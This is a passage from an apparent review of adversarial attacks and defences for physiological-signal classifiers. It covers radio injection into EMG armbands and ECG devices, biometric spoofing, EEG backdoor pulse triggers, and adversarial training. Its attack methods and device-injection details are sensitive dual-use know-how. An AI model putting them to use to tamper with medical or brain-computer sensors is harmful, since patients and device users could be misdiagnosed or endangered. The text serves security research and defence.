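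An EMG amplifier should ignore 433 MHz. But the armband's unshielded circuit board acts as an antenna, and no real amplifier is perfectly linear, so its output contains a small term proportional to the square of its input. If m(t) is the perturbation and the radio signal is A[1 + k·m(t)]·cos(2πft), squaring it produces the low-frequency part

(A²/2) · [1 + k·m(t)]²,

which includes the term A²k·m(t). Filters remove whatever stays at radio frequencies, and the perturbation ends up added to the muscle signal.

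The table shows EMGNet's accuracy in per cent at two distances and two transmitter powers. The last column is the share of gestures that the network misclassified as the one the attacker wanted, at 1 m and 1 mW. "Fixed signal" imitates an earlier radio attack on EEG that does not use the network's gradients.

| Interference | 1 m, 1 mW | 3 m, 1 mW | 1 m, 10 mW | Attacker's gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
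| None | 97.8 | – | – | – |
| Random noise | 75.2 | 93.0 | 63.0 | 1.1 |
| Fixed signal | 71.2 | 94.2 | – | 5.4 |
| Computed perturbation | 58.3 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 25.2 |

Random radio noise alone caused a drop of 22.6 points at 1 m, more than half of the 39.5-point drop caused by the computed perturbation. Computing the perturbation matters more for producing the specific gesture the attacker chose, which random noise almost never did.

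Xie describes the injection as physical, with someone wearing the armband and making gestures in a five-by-five-metre room while the transmitter runs. However, the paper also says that the experiments used the Myo dataset, an existing collection of recordings, and recordings can't pick up a radio signal. It doesn't say how many people wore the armband or show a trace recorded during an attack. The reader can't tell how much of the evaluation used live signals.

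Some of the paper's numbers are also questionable. The discussion gives the accuracy under attack as 39.5%, apparently confusing it with the 39.5-point fall. At 1 m, the accuracy is 58.3% at both 1 mW and about 3 mW, but it falls steeply at 10 mW. The perturbation is 1–10% of the muscle signal's amplitude in most of the paper but 10–50% in one passage, and the stated signal-to-noise ratio of 10–20 dB corresponds to 10–32%. The abstract gives the tones' frequencies as 50–150 Hz, but an armband that takes 200 samples per second can't correctly represent anything above 100 Hz.

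The mechanism is plausible, and a transmitter close to an unshielded armband could well disrupt it. The exact figures, especially the advantage over random noise, need to be independently replicated before anyone relies on them.

### The earlier work on EMG

Xie's account of earlier attacks is also hard to verify. Xie writes that FGSM lowered accuracy from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, citing mainly a 2021 conference paper by Yamagata, Uchida and Sakano on adversarial surface-EMG examples. Title searches find neither that paper nor a second reference, a 2022 conference paper on universal perturbations for high-density EMG, which uses a grid of many closely spaced electrodes.

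There is a journal article on the second subject, *Detecting the universal adversarial perturbations on high-density sEMG signals* by Xue, Wu and colleagues (2022). Its first author's surname and year match Xie's reference, but its title, co-authors and place of publication don't. The paper in Xie's reference may exist even though the search didn't find it, but the fall to nearly 0% should not count as evidence until someone can produce its source.

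Better evidence that EMG networks are vulnerable comes from work on a defence. In *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks*, Neacsu, Pesquet and Burileanu (2024) trained gesture networks under a limit on how quickly the output can change with the input. Using forearm signals from two datasets, they compared these with conventionally trained networks in three scenarios, under white-box and black-box attacks. The constrained networks were more robust, which implies that the attacks degraded the conventional networks more.

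An attacker might also target the wireless link instead of the electrodes. In *Frequency Interception and Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Myoelectric-Computer Interface Signal Transmission*, Szczesniak (2025) used the same model of software-controlled radio as Xie to monitor a Cyton board, a research device that digitises EMG and sends it to a computer. The board hopped between three narrow bands near 2.418, 2.444 and 2.468 GHz. Szczesniak also found that bending and extending the wrist produce EMG with significantly different average frequencies, and suggests that an attacker could imitate one of these movements by sending false signals with that movement's frequencies.

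Szczesniak discusses this injection under the heading of theoretical attacks. An attacker who knew the bands would still have to follow the hopping, decode the board's data packets and insert false ones that the receiver accepts.

### Does a muscle signal hide an attack?

A surface EMG is the sum of many pulses, each lasting about 8–14 milliseconds, from groups of muscle fibres that fire at different times, so it looks like noise. The clinicians who spotted Han and colleagues' plain PGD perturbations in ECGs could look at the smooth stretches between heartbeats. An EMG has no smooth stretches while the muscle is contracting, so a perturbation is easier to hide.

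EMG also differs from ECG in where the correct label comes from. An expert can read an arrhythmia from an ECG trace, whereas the label of an EMG window is the movement the person made. Asking experts whether an altered EMG trace still shows a closed fist would therefore make little sense. For EMG, "unnoticeable" has to mean either that the perturbation is small compared with the muscle signal or that the user doesn't notice its effect.

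An attacker probably needs a larger perturbation, relative to the signal, for EMG than for ECG, because EMG classifiers use shorter windows. EMGNet's input is about a quarter of a second of signal, with 52 samples on each of eight channels, or 416 numbers. In a linear classifier with n inputs, a computed perturbation has an advantage of √n over random noise, which is about 20 for EMGNet's input size and 95 for a 30-second ECG. If the same radio wave reaches all eight electrodes, the attacker can choose only 52 numbers. Random noise did a large share of the damage in Xie's results, which fits this reasoning, but one doubtful experiment can't confirm it.

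An attacker who transmits continuously also risks being detected. When the muscle relaxes, the EMG is nearly flat but the added tones remain, so anyone viewing the signal would see them, and simple software could look for them.

The biggest difference from ECG is that the user of an EMG system watches the hand or cursor respond. Someone with a prosthetic hand knows at once that it opened when it should have closed, whereas a patient can't feel that software has misread an ECG. But EMG systems already make mistakes, so the user is less likely to suspect an attack and would probably blame a loose electrode. *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026) attributes much of the variation in EMG to electrode placement, the tissue under the electrodes and sweat, and notes that this variation makes it hard for decoders to work with new users and sessions. *Impact of Noise on Deep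 Learning-Based Pseudo-Online Gesture Recognition* starts from the observation that everyday disturbances substantially degrade gesture recognition.

User correction helps more in some tasks than in others. A user can steer a drifting cursor back to its target, but if an attack makes a prosthetic hand release a hot drink, the user will notice the error too late. Many controllers combine decisions from several successive windows, which removes scattered errors, but a perturbation that favours the same gesture in every window could still cause errors.

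Researchers can't measure these effects by attacking recorded EMG, because the person in the recording doesn't react. *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* raises the same objection to synthetic EMG generated for movements fixed in advance, and argues for models that simulate the whole chain from nerve signals to muscles to the physical hand, so that a virtual user can respond. Such a simulator would let researchers attack a prosthesis without endangering anyone. They could then measure how often the user completes a task, which matters more than accuracy on single windows.

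### Pulse, eye movements and multi-sensor monitors

A watch records the pulse as a photoplethysmogram (PPG) by shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back, which varies with the volume of blood in the arteries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* describes a model by Guo and colleagues that predicts the onset of atrial fibrillation from the PPG of Huawei watches and wristbands, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%. Such a model would be an obvious target, but the only pulse attack in the review concerns identification, and the review gives no success rate for it.

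The review covers eye-movement signals only as part of a general test. An electrooculogram (EOG) records voltage changes around the eyes as they move. Karim and colleagues attacked two types of classifier on 42 time-series datasets, including two in which people traced the strokes of Japanese katakana characters with their eyes. They trained a second network to turn any input into an adversarial example. The method needs the complete recording to compute the perturbation, so it would not work on a live signal. The review reports no separate results for the eye-movement data.

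*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, reports large drops in accuracy for models that use motion sensors, which most wearables contain. FGSM lowered the accuracy of one activity-recognition network from 95.1% to 3.4%, and of a convolutional network from 93.1% to 16.8%. The survey doesn't state the perturbation budget alongside these figures, so they could reflect large changes to the signal. Attacks transferred between sensors on different parts of the body at rates from 0% to 80%. All of these attacks were run on data files, and the survey found no physically tested attack on wearable motion sensors. Attacks on WiFi and radar sensing, however, succeeded 70–97% of the time in hardware tests.

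Attacks can also work against monitors that combine several signals. Newaz and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, attacked a health-monitoring system that used ten vital signs, including ECG, EEG, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood glucose. White-box and black-box attacks both significantly degraded four classifiers, though the review gives no percentages.

Combining signals should help most when they measure the same thing. An ECG and a PPG both show each heartbeat, so an attacker who changes the heart rate in one has to change it in the other. This is a minor obstacle if the attacker can edit the combined file, but a bigger one if each sensor needs its own physical attack. Xie expects that adding the Myo armband's motion sensor to its EMG would limit the error rate under the radio attack to 20–30%, compared with 42% for EMG alone, but did not test this.

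### Forging an identity

Some systems use body signals as passwords. They store a template of each user's signal during enrolment. To authenticate someone, the system checks whether a new recording matches that person's template closely enough. To identify someone, it looks for the best match among all stored templates. A spoofing attack presents a false signal that the system accepts as the victim's.

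The review describes spoofing attacks on three kinds of signal:

- **ECG:** Eberz and colleagues computed a function that reshapes the attacker's own ECG to resemble the victim's. It worked even when the attacker and the victim used different recording devices, and the simplest way to present the result was to play it as a sound file on an ordinary audio player. Karimian and colleagues needed as little as one segment of the victim's ECG and only a linear function.
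- **PPG:** Karimian used a similar method to imitate a victim's pulse signal.
- **EEG:** Maiorana and colleagues' attack, which follows the system's matching scores, needs no recording of the victim.

The most detailed figures are for EMG. No one produces exactly the same EMG twice, so a system can reject a stolen recording as a copy. *Synthetic EMG Based on Adversarial Style Transfer* (Kang, Jiang and Shull, 2023) describes an attack that gets around this with a generative network, which extracts a person's style from short leaked fragments and produces new EMG with different content in that style. In tests with gesture data from 18 people and three deep classifiers, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time at confusing the identification and 91.5% of the time at manipulating it.

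The second figure is more impressive. A random guess among 18 people would succeed less than 6% of the time at "manipulating" the system, if that means getting it to name a chosen person, but 94% of the time at "confusing" it, if that means getting it to name anyone but the right person.

Forging an identity places different constraints on an attacker than altering a diagnosis. Someone who alters an ECG to hide atrial fibrillation has to start from that patient's recording x and add a perturbation δ small enough (‖δ‖ ≤ ε) that a cardiologist would still see the arrhythmia. A forger who wants to pass as person v only needs a signal x′ that the model f identifies as v, so that f(x′) = v, and that passes as a genuine recording. The signal can be synthetic or come from the forger's own body, it can differ from the original as much as necessary, and usually no human looks at it.

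The review treats these forgeries as adversarial examples, with the attacker's ECG as the original and the victim's identity as the target class. That stretches the definition, because if the reshaped ECG really has the form of the victim's heartbeat, the network has classified that form correctly, much as a network that detects convincingly forged ST elevation has classified the trace correctly. Making the network less sensitive to small perturbations would then do little good. The system needs evidence that the signal comes from a living person at that moment, for example by asking for a movement the forger could not have predicted.

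A leak also has longer-lasting consequences when a signal is used for identification than when it is used for diagnosis, because a hospital can repeat a suspicious ECG but a person can't replace a stolen heart rhythm. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Cancelable HD-sEMG-Based Biometrics for Cross-Application Discrepant Personal Identification*, point out that most traditional biometrics can't be cancelled and are the same in every application, so one theft can compromise several accounts. They propose high-density EMG as a cancelable alternative. Muscles suit this purpose better than the heart because a person can choose to contract them differently.

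## Can an attack succeed on a live signal from a real device?

Attackers can get false signals into real heart, brain and muscle sensors, and in some experiments this was enough to take over a brain-computer interface. Delivering a small, precisely computed perturbation is much harder. Perturbations designed for live ECGs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but when researchers injected computed perturbations into a real sensor, they changed only 3 to 5 of 40 diagnoses.

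### Four obstacles

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* lists four reasons why an attack that works on a stored EEG may fail on a live one:

1. **It depends on the recording.** FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each recording, which a live attacker doesn't have in advance.
2. **It depends on the channel.** The perturbation has a different waveform for each electrode, and an attacker outside the device can't easily address the electrodes one by one.
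3. **It needs samples that don't exist yet.** The gradient at each sample depends on the whole recording. To work out what to add in the first second of a 30-second ECG, PGD needs the other 29 seconds.
4. **It needs exact timing.** A 10 Hz wave that arrives 50 milliseconds late is upside down, so it may push the classifier's score the wrong way.

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, but may still need several waveforms and a known start time to use it. Liu and colleagues therefore tried shorter universal perturbations on fewer channels, which an attacker can add anywhere in a trial. According to the review, these generally worked, but shortening them or using fewer channels made them less effective.

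The table shows which obstacles each attack overcomes. The EEG ratings come from the review, whose first author, Dongrui Wu, also worked on most of the attacks. The last two rows apply the same criteria to two attacks on single-lead ECGs. One is the live-signal version of the attack by Chen and colleagues. In the other, described in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues injected "adversarial beats" into a sensor.

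| Attack | Works on any recording | Same waveform on all channels | Computed in advance | Works at any start time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks on single EEG trials | no | no | no | no |
| Templates against P300 and SSVEP spellers | yes | no | yes | no |
| Universal EEG perturbations | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Square waves against SSVEP spellers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Narrow-pulse backdoor | yes | yes | yes | yes |
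| Chen and colleagues, live ECG | within one class | single lead | yes | yes |
| Adversarial beats | yes | single lead | yes | within a heartbeat |

An attack designed to work on a live signal may have been tested only on recorded files. A real device can also interfere with the attack, because its filters remove some frequencies, its circuits add noise, and its software may cut the signal into heartbeats before a network classifies it. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* builds physical constraints into attacks on deep networks that decode a user's intentions.

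### Expectation over transformations

An ordinary attack looks for the perturbation that works best at one alignment with the signal. Expectation over transformations looks for a perturbation that works well on average over the changes it may undergo on the way to the network. If the only uncertainty is a delay of s samples, the attack minimises

Eₛ[ L(x + Sₛ(δ), t) ],

where Sₛ(δ) is the delayed perturbation, t is the class the attacker wants, L is the loss for that class and Eₛ is the average over all delays. Computing every delay would take too long, so the attack draws delays at random at each step and follows the resulting gradient. The method comes from work on images. Athalye and colleagues made a three-dimensional turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from every viewpoint.

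The method can't succeed against every classifier. A linear classifier has a fixed weight for each sample, so a delayed perturbation is multiplied by the wrong weights. Averaged over all delays, its effect is zero unless it moves the whole trace up or down. A convolutional network instead slides the same filters along the recording, so a shift-resistant perturbation can work because a shape that raises the network's output in one place will often do so elsewhere.

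### A simulated attack on live ECGs

Chen and colleagues had no patient simulator to test a physical attack on, so they imitated the conditions of such an attack in software. They computed each perturbation from a single ECG, using expectation over transformations to make it resistant to delays. They also removed the perturbation's frequencies below 0.05 Hz and at 50 and 60 Hz, because ECG devices filter out slow drift and mains hum.

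For each of the 12 pairs of original and target class, the researchers made ten perturbations and tested them on 100 randomly chosen ECGs of the original class. They shifted each perturbation by a random amount 200 times and passed it through either the filter they had used to compute it or one that combined two filter types common in ECG devices.

When the perturbation was as long as the recording, the attack succeeded between 97.45% and 100% of the time for every pair and both filters, and Chen and colleagues report an overall success rate of 99.64%. Making a noisy recording look normal was the hardest task.

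An attacker who transmits for 30 seconds near a patient risks being noticed, so the researchers also tested perturbations of 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 seconds. In most cases, the shorter perturbations succeeded much less often. The success rate fell least when the target was "other rhythm", perhaps because that class covers so many different signals. It also fell more slowly when the target was atrial fibrillation, probably because a network that finds fibrillation in one part of a recording gives the whole recording that label.

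These success rates don't measure whether anyone would notice the attack. Chen and colleagues set a minimum size for these perturbations, because larger ones work better on unfamiliar ECGs, but they don't report what it was. The cardiologists in their reader study saw only the perturbations made for stored files.

Both simulated filters were also milder than the one in the hand-held device that recorded the PhysioNet 2017 dataset. That device keeps only 0.5–40 Hz, so it would remove parts of a perturbation that the simulated filters let through. The attacker also needs to know the patient's current rhythm, because each perturbation was tested only on ECGs of the class it came from.

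### Adversarial beats on a real sensor

Ono and colleagues attacked a network that classifies heartbeats one at a time. It was trained on the MIT-BIH database and was 93.4% accurate. They computed two perturbations, each shorter than a heartbeat. One was meant to make any heartbeat look like a premature beat from the upper part of the heart (supraventricular), and the other like a premature beat from the lower chambers (ventricular).

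The attack used expectation over transformations so that each perturbation would work on any type of heartbeat and at any position within it. A penalty discouraged frequencies that the device's 0.5–50 Hz filter would remove. The perturbation also had to stay low enough that the software would not mistake it for an extra heartbeat.

In simulation, the supraventricular perturbation succeeded 65.4% of the time and the ventricular one 56.2%. These rates partly reflect the chosen thresholds, because the algorithm kept lowering the amplitude as long as the success rate stayed above a threshold. This was 65% for the supraventricular perturbation and lower for the ventricular one.

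The perturbations were still large. Their ℓ∞ norms were 0.19 and 0.40 on heartbeats rescaled from 0 to 1. For a heartbeat 1 mV high, that is 190 and 400 µV, compared with the 10 µV that Han and colleagues probably allowed. Ono and colleagues accept that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious.

For the physical test, they attached an electrode to the chest of a healthy volunteer and wired a second device between the ECG amplifier and the converter that digitises the signal. This device read the ECG for five seconds and measured the rhythm and height of the heartbeats. It then scaled the perturbation to match and added copies at the same rhythm. Each trial lasted two minutes and included 40 injections. They ran ten trials with each perturbation and ten without any.

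On average, the supraventricular perturbation produced about five extra premature beats per trial, and the ventricular one about three. The figure of five is less certain because the network misclassified 7.8% of the volunteer's heartbeats, or about 12 per trial, as supraventricular premature beats even without any injection, and Ono and colleagues don't report how much this number varied between trials. The network seems to have found no ventricular premature beats in the control trials, so the three extra ventricular beats are easier to attribute to the attack.

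They argue that even a few successes could help a dishonest clinician bill for unnecessary treatment, because three or four premature beats in a row are a warning sign. But if the successes were independent, an attack that works on one beat in eight would alone produce three in a row in fewer than one trial in ten.

### Why simulation and hardware disagree

The table sets the two studies side by side.

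| | Chen and colleagues, simulation | Ono and colleagues, simulation | Ono and colleagues, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network classifies | a whole recording | one heartbeat | one heartbeat |
| Length of the perturbation | 30 seconds | less than a heartbeat | less than a heartbeat |
| Largest change | not given | 19% or 40% of the heartbeat's height | scaled to the same proportions |
| Timing | random | random within the heartbeat | follows the rhythm of the previous five seconds |
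| Success | 97–100% | 65% and 56% | about 5 and 3 of 40 |

Much of the gap appears before any hardware is involved. Ono and colleagues' adversarial beats are much shorter than Chen and colleagues' perturbations, which became weaker when shortened. Ono and colleagues also deliberately reduced the amplitude.

The hardware accounts for the rest, a fall from 65% to about 12% for one perturbation and from 56% to about 8% for the other. Ono and colleagues suggest several causes. The electronics added noise, and the device stretched each perturbation according to the average gap between heartbeats, although the gaps vary. A perturbation that landed on the tall spike of a heartbeat raised the beat's maximum, which shrank the rest of the beat when the software rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

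Expectation over transformations protects a perturbation only against the changes included in the average. Ono and colleagues included delays and different heartbeats, but not noise or errors in length and height. An attacker who measured these errors and included them would probably do better, so 3 to 5 in 40 is not an upper limit. However, the experiment gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and a wired connection to the sensor, neither of which an outsider would have.

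### Injecting signals by radio

An attacker may be able to inject a false signal without a wired connection to the device. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used electromagnetic waves to put false heartbeats into an ECG machine. The machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute, although it was connected to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart no longer pumps blood. The set-up favoured the attack because two leads were disconnected and lay within 5 cm of the transmitting antenna.

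The researchers also tested three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker. In open air, false signals stopped all four from pacing at distances of 0.7 to 1.6 metres, and made one defibrillator deliver a shock from 1.7 metres away. The range was much shorter in tests that imitated the body. The attack worked from up to 5 cm away when only the tips of the leads were in salt water, and from up to 8 cm when a defibrillator was inside a synthetic human body. It failed when the whole device was under salt water. Tech Briefs' *Improving the Security of Sensors in Implantable Medical Devices* reports that the researchers knew of no real case of such tampering and thought it would be extremely difficult outside the laboratory.

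Chen and colleagues propose using this kind of injection to deliver adversarial perturbations. However, *Ghost Talk* involved no neural network, and its false signals had to be strong enough to mask the real heartbeat signal. An adversarial perturbation has to stay small and keep its exact shape, so it must be transmitted far more precisely.

EEG equipment is more exposed than an implant because its electrodes and cables are outside the body. In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) placed an electrode cap on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp, and transmitted signals to the cap from about a metre away. The cap and its recording board picked up the signals, but a 10 Hz sine wave arrived with other frequencies mixed in, which suggests that a finely computed perturbation would also be distorted.

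To measure the effect on seizure detectors, they scaled the recorded interference to the range of a public EEG dataset and added it digitally to the test files, so the experiment was only partly physical. A convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean data to 36.8% with the 10 Hz sine wave, 25.6% with a 10 Hz square wave, and 20% with noise at 4–7 Hz. Seizures make up 20% of the dataset, so in the last case the network was classifying every recording as a seizure. A 40 Hz sine wave had no effect on the network.

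The other detectors had different weaknesses. A decision tree was still 88% accurate with the 10 Hz sine wave, while a support vector machine's accuracy fell to 29%.

Most of the errors were false alarms, and Hossen and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could hide a real seizure. That is probably harder, because seizures usually produce large rhythmic waves. Strong interference can imitate those waves, but to hide a seizure the attacker has to mask or cancel them. Hossen and colleagues also didn't use any network's gradients to compute their signals. Their results show that interference about as strong as the EEG disrupts detectors, but not that a hidden perturbation would.

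Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, sent false brain waves by radio to three EEG devices: a research system, an open-source board and a consumer headset. They could then make a virtual keyboard type any character they chose, crash a drone controlled by EEG, and make a meditation program report a meditative state that the user was not in.

These attacks need no access to the data stream, but like the square waves used against SSVEP spellers, they are closer to forgery than to adversarial examples. Xie's radio attack on an EMG armband did use a network's gradients, but it may not have used live signals.

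### Intercepting the wireless link

Zhang and Wu's "jamming module" changes the EEG between the device and the neural network. The review argues that such a module is feasible because researchers have intercepted a consumer EEG headset's Bluetooth data, modified them and sent them back to the headset. This only partly supports the claim, because an attacker trying to fool a decoder on a phone or computer has to alter the data travelling from the headset to the decoder, and the review describes modified data going to the headset.

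An attacker who did control the link in that direction would avoid most of the four obstacles. The data are digital, so the attacker could change every sample on every channel exactly. The attacker could also hold the data back for the length of one trial, often about a second, to get the whole trial before the decoder received any of it, and then use FGSM to compute a perturbation in a single step. The user might notice the lag, especially when steering a wheelchair, but it would be harder to notice with a slow spelling system.

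### Changing what the user sees

*Adversarial Stimuli* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2022) changed the picture on the screen rather than the signal or the decoder. Seven people played the video game Pong through a 14-channel EEG headset. They imagined throwing a ball to move the paddle up and kicking one to move it down. In the attacked version, the paddle and ball flickered at 20 Hz at random intervals.

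All seven did worse, with their average score falling from 17.1 to 8 in the full game and from 6.3 to 3.7 out of 12 in a simpler exercise with a stationary ball. In the recordings from the exercise, the 8–12 Hz rhythms that help a decoder recognise imagined movements were weaker during the flicker. The EEG did not show the increase at 20 Hz that would be expected if the brain were simply following the flicker.

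The experiment doesn't establish that the decoder was at fault. A flickering ball may be harder to follow with any controller, and the study didn't test people playing with a keyboard for comparison. Upadhayay and Behzadan considered whether divided attention was the cause and found little support for it in the EEG, but this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. They also don't describe any steps to rule out an effect from the order in which people played the two versions.

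The word "adversarial" also has a looser meaning here, because Upadhayay and Behzadan chose the flicker without using the model, and the flicker changed the brain activity itself. The decoder may have been working as well as it could on a poorer signal. They leave open whether an attacker could compute a more effective stimulus, as PGD computes a perturbation for a recording.

### A backdoor that needs no timing

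The narrow-pulse backdoor overcomes all four obstacles because the attacker does the difficult work at the training stage. Meng and colleagues plant it in the training data as they do their filter backdoor, but the trigger is a series of short pulses. In the main experiments, each pulse lasts 20 milliseconds and repeats every 200 milliseconds. The attacker later adds the same pulses to a live signal, without computing anything from that signal.

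The contaminated trials came from one person and amounted to about a tenth of the clean training data. The test data came from people in neither set. The table shows how often, in per cent, the pulses produced the attacker's class for EEGNet and an older decoder based on logistic regression. Pulse height is given relative to the average standard deviation of the EEG channels.

| Task | Height of the pulses | EEGNet | Logistic regression |
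|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | 10%, 20%, 30% | 17, 77, 91 | 50, 87, 96 |
| Imagined movement | 50%, 100%, 150% | 14, 56, 87 | 4, 20, 38 |
| P300 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | 6, 98, 98 | 96, 99, 99 |

The pulses had little effect on models without the backdoor. EEGNet, for example, classified less than 9% of trials as the attacker's class on all three tasks. The pulse height needed for the attack varied greatly, which Meng and colleagues attribute to differences in the recording equipment and the tasks. For imagined movements, an effective pulse was at least about as tall as the EEG's standard deviation, which is not a small change to the signal.

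The backdoor mostly left clean accuracy intact, except with the smallest P300 pulse. That pulse lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 56% for EEGNet and from 64% to 48% for logistic regression, which a developer might notice.

To remove the need for timing, Meng and colleagues started the pulses at a random point in each contaminated trial. The pulses still succeeded far more often on backdoored models than on clean ones. The attack also worked with fewer contaminated trials than the main experiments used. Against EEGNet, it succeeded about 60% of the time on error-related negativity and imagined movements with 6% of trials contaminated, and about 80% of the time on P300 with 1% contaminated.

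Many EEG systems subtract the average of all channels from each channel. This would completely remove the pulse used in the simplest version of the attack, which is identical on every channel. The attacker can avoid this by adding pulses to only some of the channels. With pulses on a random 10% of channels, EEGNet's backdoor worked 83% of the time on error-related negativity, compared with 75% when they were on all channels. On P300, however, DeepCNN's rate fell from 99% to 57%.

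Meng and colleagues got these results by adding pulses to stored recordings before filtering, and left a test on hardware to future work. Such a test would have to show that pulses from outside reach the electrodes at the right amplitude, and reach some electrodes more strongly than others.

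## Do adversarial training and constraints on the network help?

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed recordings, has the best evidence of any defence for these signals. On single-lead ECGs, it raised accuracy under attack from 43% to 80% without lowering accuracy on clean recordings. But on 12-lead ECGs, it lowered clean accuracy by 22 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 7. Penalties and constraints that make a network less sensitive to small changes have had more mixed results. All these defences address perturbations that an attacker adds while a model is in use, and offer no particular protection against backdoors.

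### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training recordings. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over all training recordings x and their correct classes y. The inner maximum is the most damage an attacker can do to one recording within the budget, and the outer minimum is the search for parameters that keep this damage low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. One training step then runs as follows:

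1. Draw a batch of recordings with their correct classes.
2. Start each perturbation at a random point within the budget and run PGD against the network as it currently stands.
3. Classify the perturbed recordings and compute the loss, using the original classes.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

The software has to compute new perturbations for every batch, because the old ones may no longer work on the updated network. This slows training, which needs about 11 forward and backward passes per batch with ten-step PGD and two with FGSM, instead of one. The finished network classifies a recording as fast as one trained without perturbations.

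### Why clean accuracy usually falls

The linear classifier with score s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b shows where the loss comes from. Let y be +1 for atrial fibrillation and −1 for a normal ECG, so that y·s(x) is positive whenever the classifier is right. An attacker can lower this number by at most ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss at

y·s(x) − ε‖w‖₁.

In the earlier example with a budget of 10 µV, the second term is 90, so a recording stays correctly classified under every possible attack only if its score is on the correct side of zero by more than 90.

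Adversarial training penalises every weight in the network. Suppose the voltage at one point of the trace is on average 5 µV higher in atrial fibrillation than in normal ECGs. A network trained in the ordinary way will use this difference because it helps a little. An attacker who can change the voltage by 10 µV can reverse it, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero, and the network loses whatever the feature contributed on clean recordings. EEG decoders probably lose more accuracy than most networks because so many of their useful features are faint.

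A network may also be too small to resist attacks without losing some accuracy on clean recordings. Keeping the decision boundary at least ε away from every recording can take a more complicated function than just separating the classes.

### Does aligning the EEG avoid the loss?

Early work on EEG borrowed its defences from image recognition. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) compared five kinds of adversarial training on three EEG datasets in *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They knew of no defence designed for EEG at the time. Meng, Jiang and Wu (2023) then compared a wider range of defences in *Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces*. According to *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024), the benchmark showed that defences taken directly from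 other fields lower a decoder's accuracy on unaltered EEG.

ABAT tries to avoid this by first removing some of the differences between people and sessions. Its method, Euclidean alignment, takes the n trials X₁ to Xₙ from one person or session and computes their average covariance matrix,

R = (1/n) Σ XᵢXᵢᵀ,

which records how strong each electrode's signal is and how the electrodes vary together. It then replaces each trial Xᵢ with R^(−1/2)Xᵢ. After this step the average covariance is the identity matrix for everyone, so trials of the same class from different people lie closer together. Adversarial training has to keep a margin around every trial, and this should be easier when the classes are more compact.

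The ABAT paper reports that combining alignment with adversarial training makes EEG decoders both more accurate and more robust. Its experiments cover five datasets and three networks (EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN), and it reports that training with FGSM is much faster than with PGD. But alignment alone usually improves an EEG decoder, so an aligned, adversarially trained network can be more accurate than an ordinary one even if adversarial training lowered its accuracy. Isolating the effect of adversarial training requires comparing two aligned networks, only one of them adversarially trained.

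A later study from the same laboratory, *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026), allows this comparison. It applied Euclidean alignment to every method and trained EEGNet both normally and with FGSM at 0.03 standard deviations. The table shows balanced accuracy (%) on clean EEG from people outside the training data. MI stands for imagined movements and ERP for event-related potentials such as the P300.

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SAFE |
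|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI1 | 6 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 41.9 |
| MI2 (BNCI2014001) | 4 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.5 |
| MI3 | 2 | 77.5 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| ERP1 | 2 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| ERP2 | 2 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 71.5 |

Despite the alignment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 10 points on four of the five datasets. Alignment is therefore not enough to prevent this loss for new users. This doesn't refute the ABAT results, which come mainly from new sessions with people whose data the networks were trained on.

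Alignment also complicates the perturbation budget, because it mixes the electrodes' signals and amplifies combinations that normally vary little. If the experimenters apply a limit of 0.03 standard deviations to the aligned signals, it corresponds to a different limit at the electrodes. A small change at the electrodes could become a larger one after alignment.

### What SAFE adds

SAFE uses federated learning to train a shared decoder without collecting anyone's EEG. Each participant's computer trains a copy of the network on that person's recordings and sends only the parameters to a server, which averages them. Jia and colleagues add three components to this method.

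- **Local normalisation.** EEGNet repeatedly rescales its internal signals to a standard mean and spread. Networks normally fix these two values after training, but SAFE computes them afresh from each small batch of trials, so the network adapts to a new user.
- **Adversarial training.** Each computer generates FGSM examples from its own recordings. Jia and colleagues chose FGSM because participants' computers may be slow.
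- **Weight perturbation.** Before each update, the software moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, by about 1% of their size, and computes the gradient there. It then applies the update to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small changes to the parameters do little harm.

The components were tested separately on two datasets. The white-box figures are averages over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with perturbation budgets of 0.01 to 0.05 standard deviations (ℓ∞). The black-box figures come from two attacks that only query the network, with budgets up to 0.1. All figures are balanced accuracies in per cent.

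| Components | MI1: clean, white-box, black-box | ERP1: clean, white-box, black-box |
|---|---|---|
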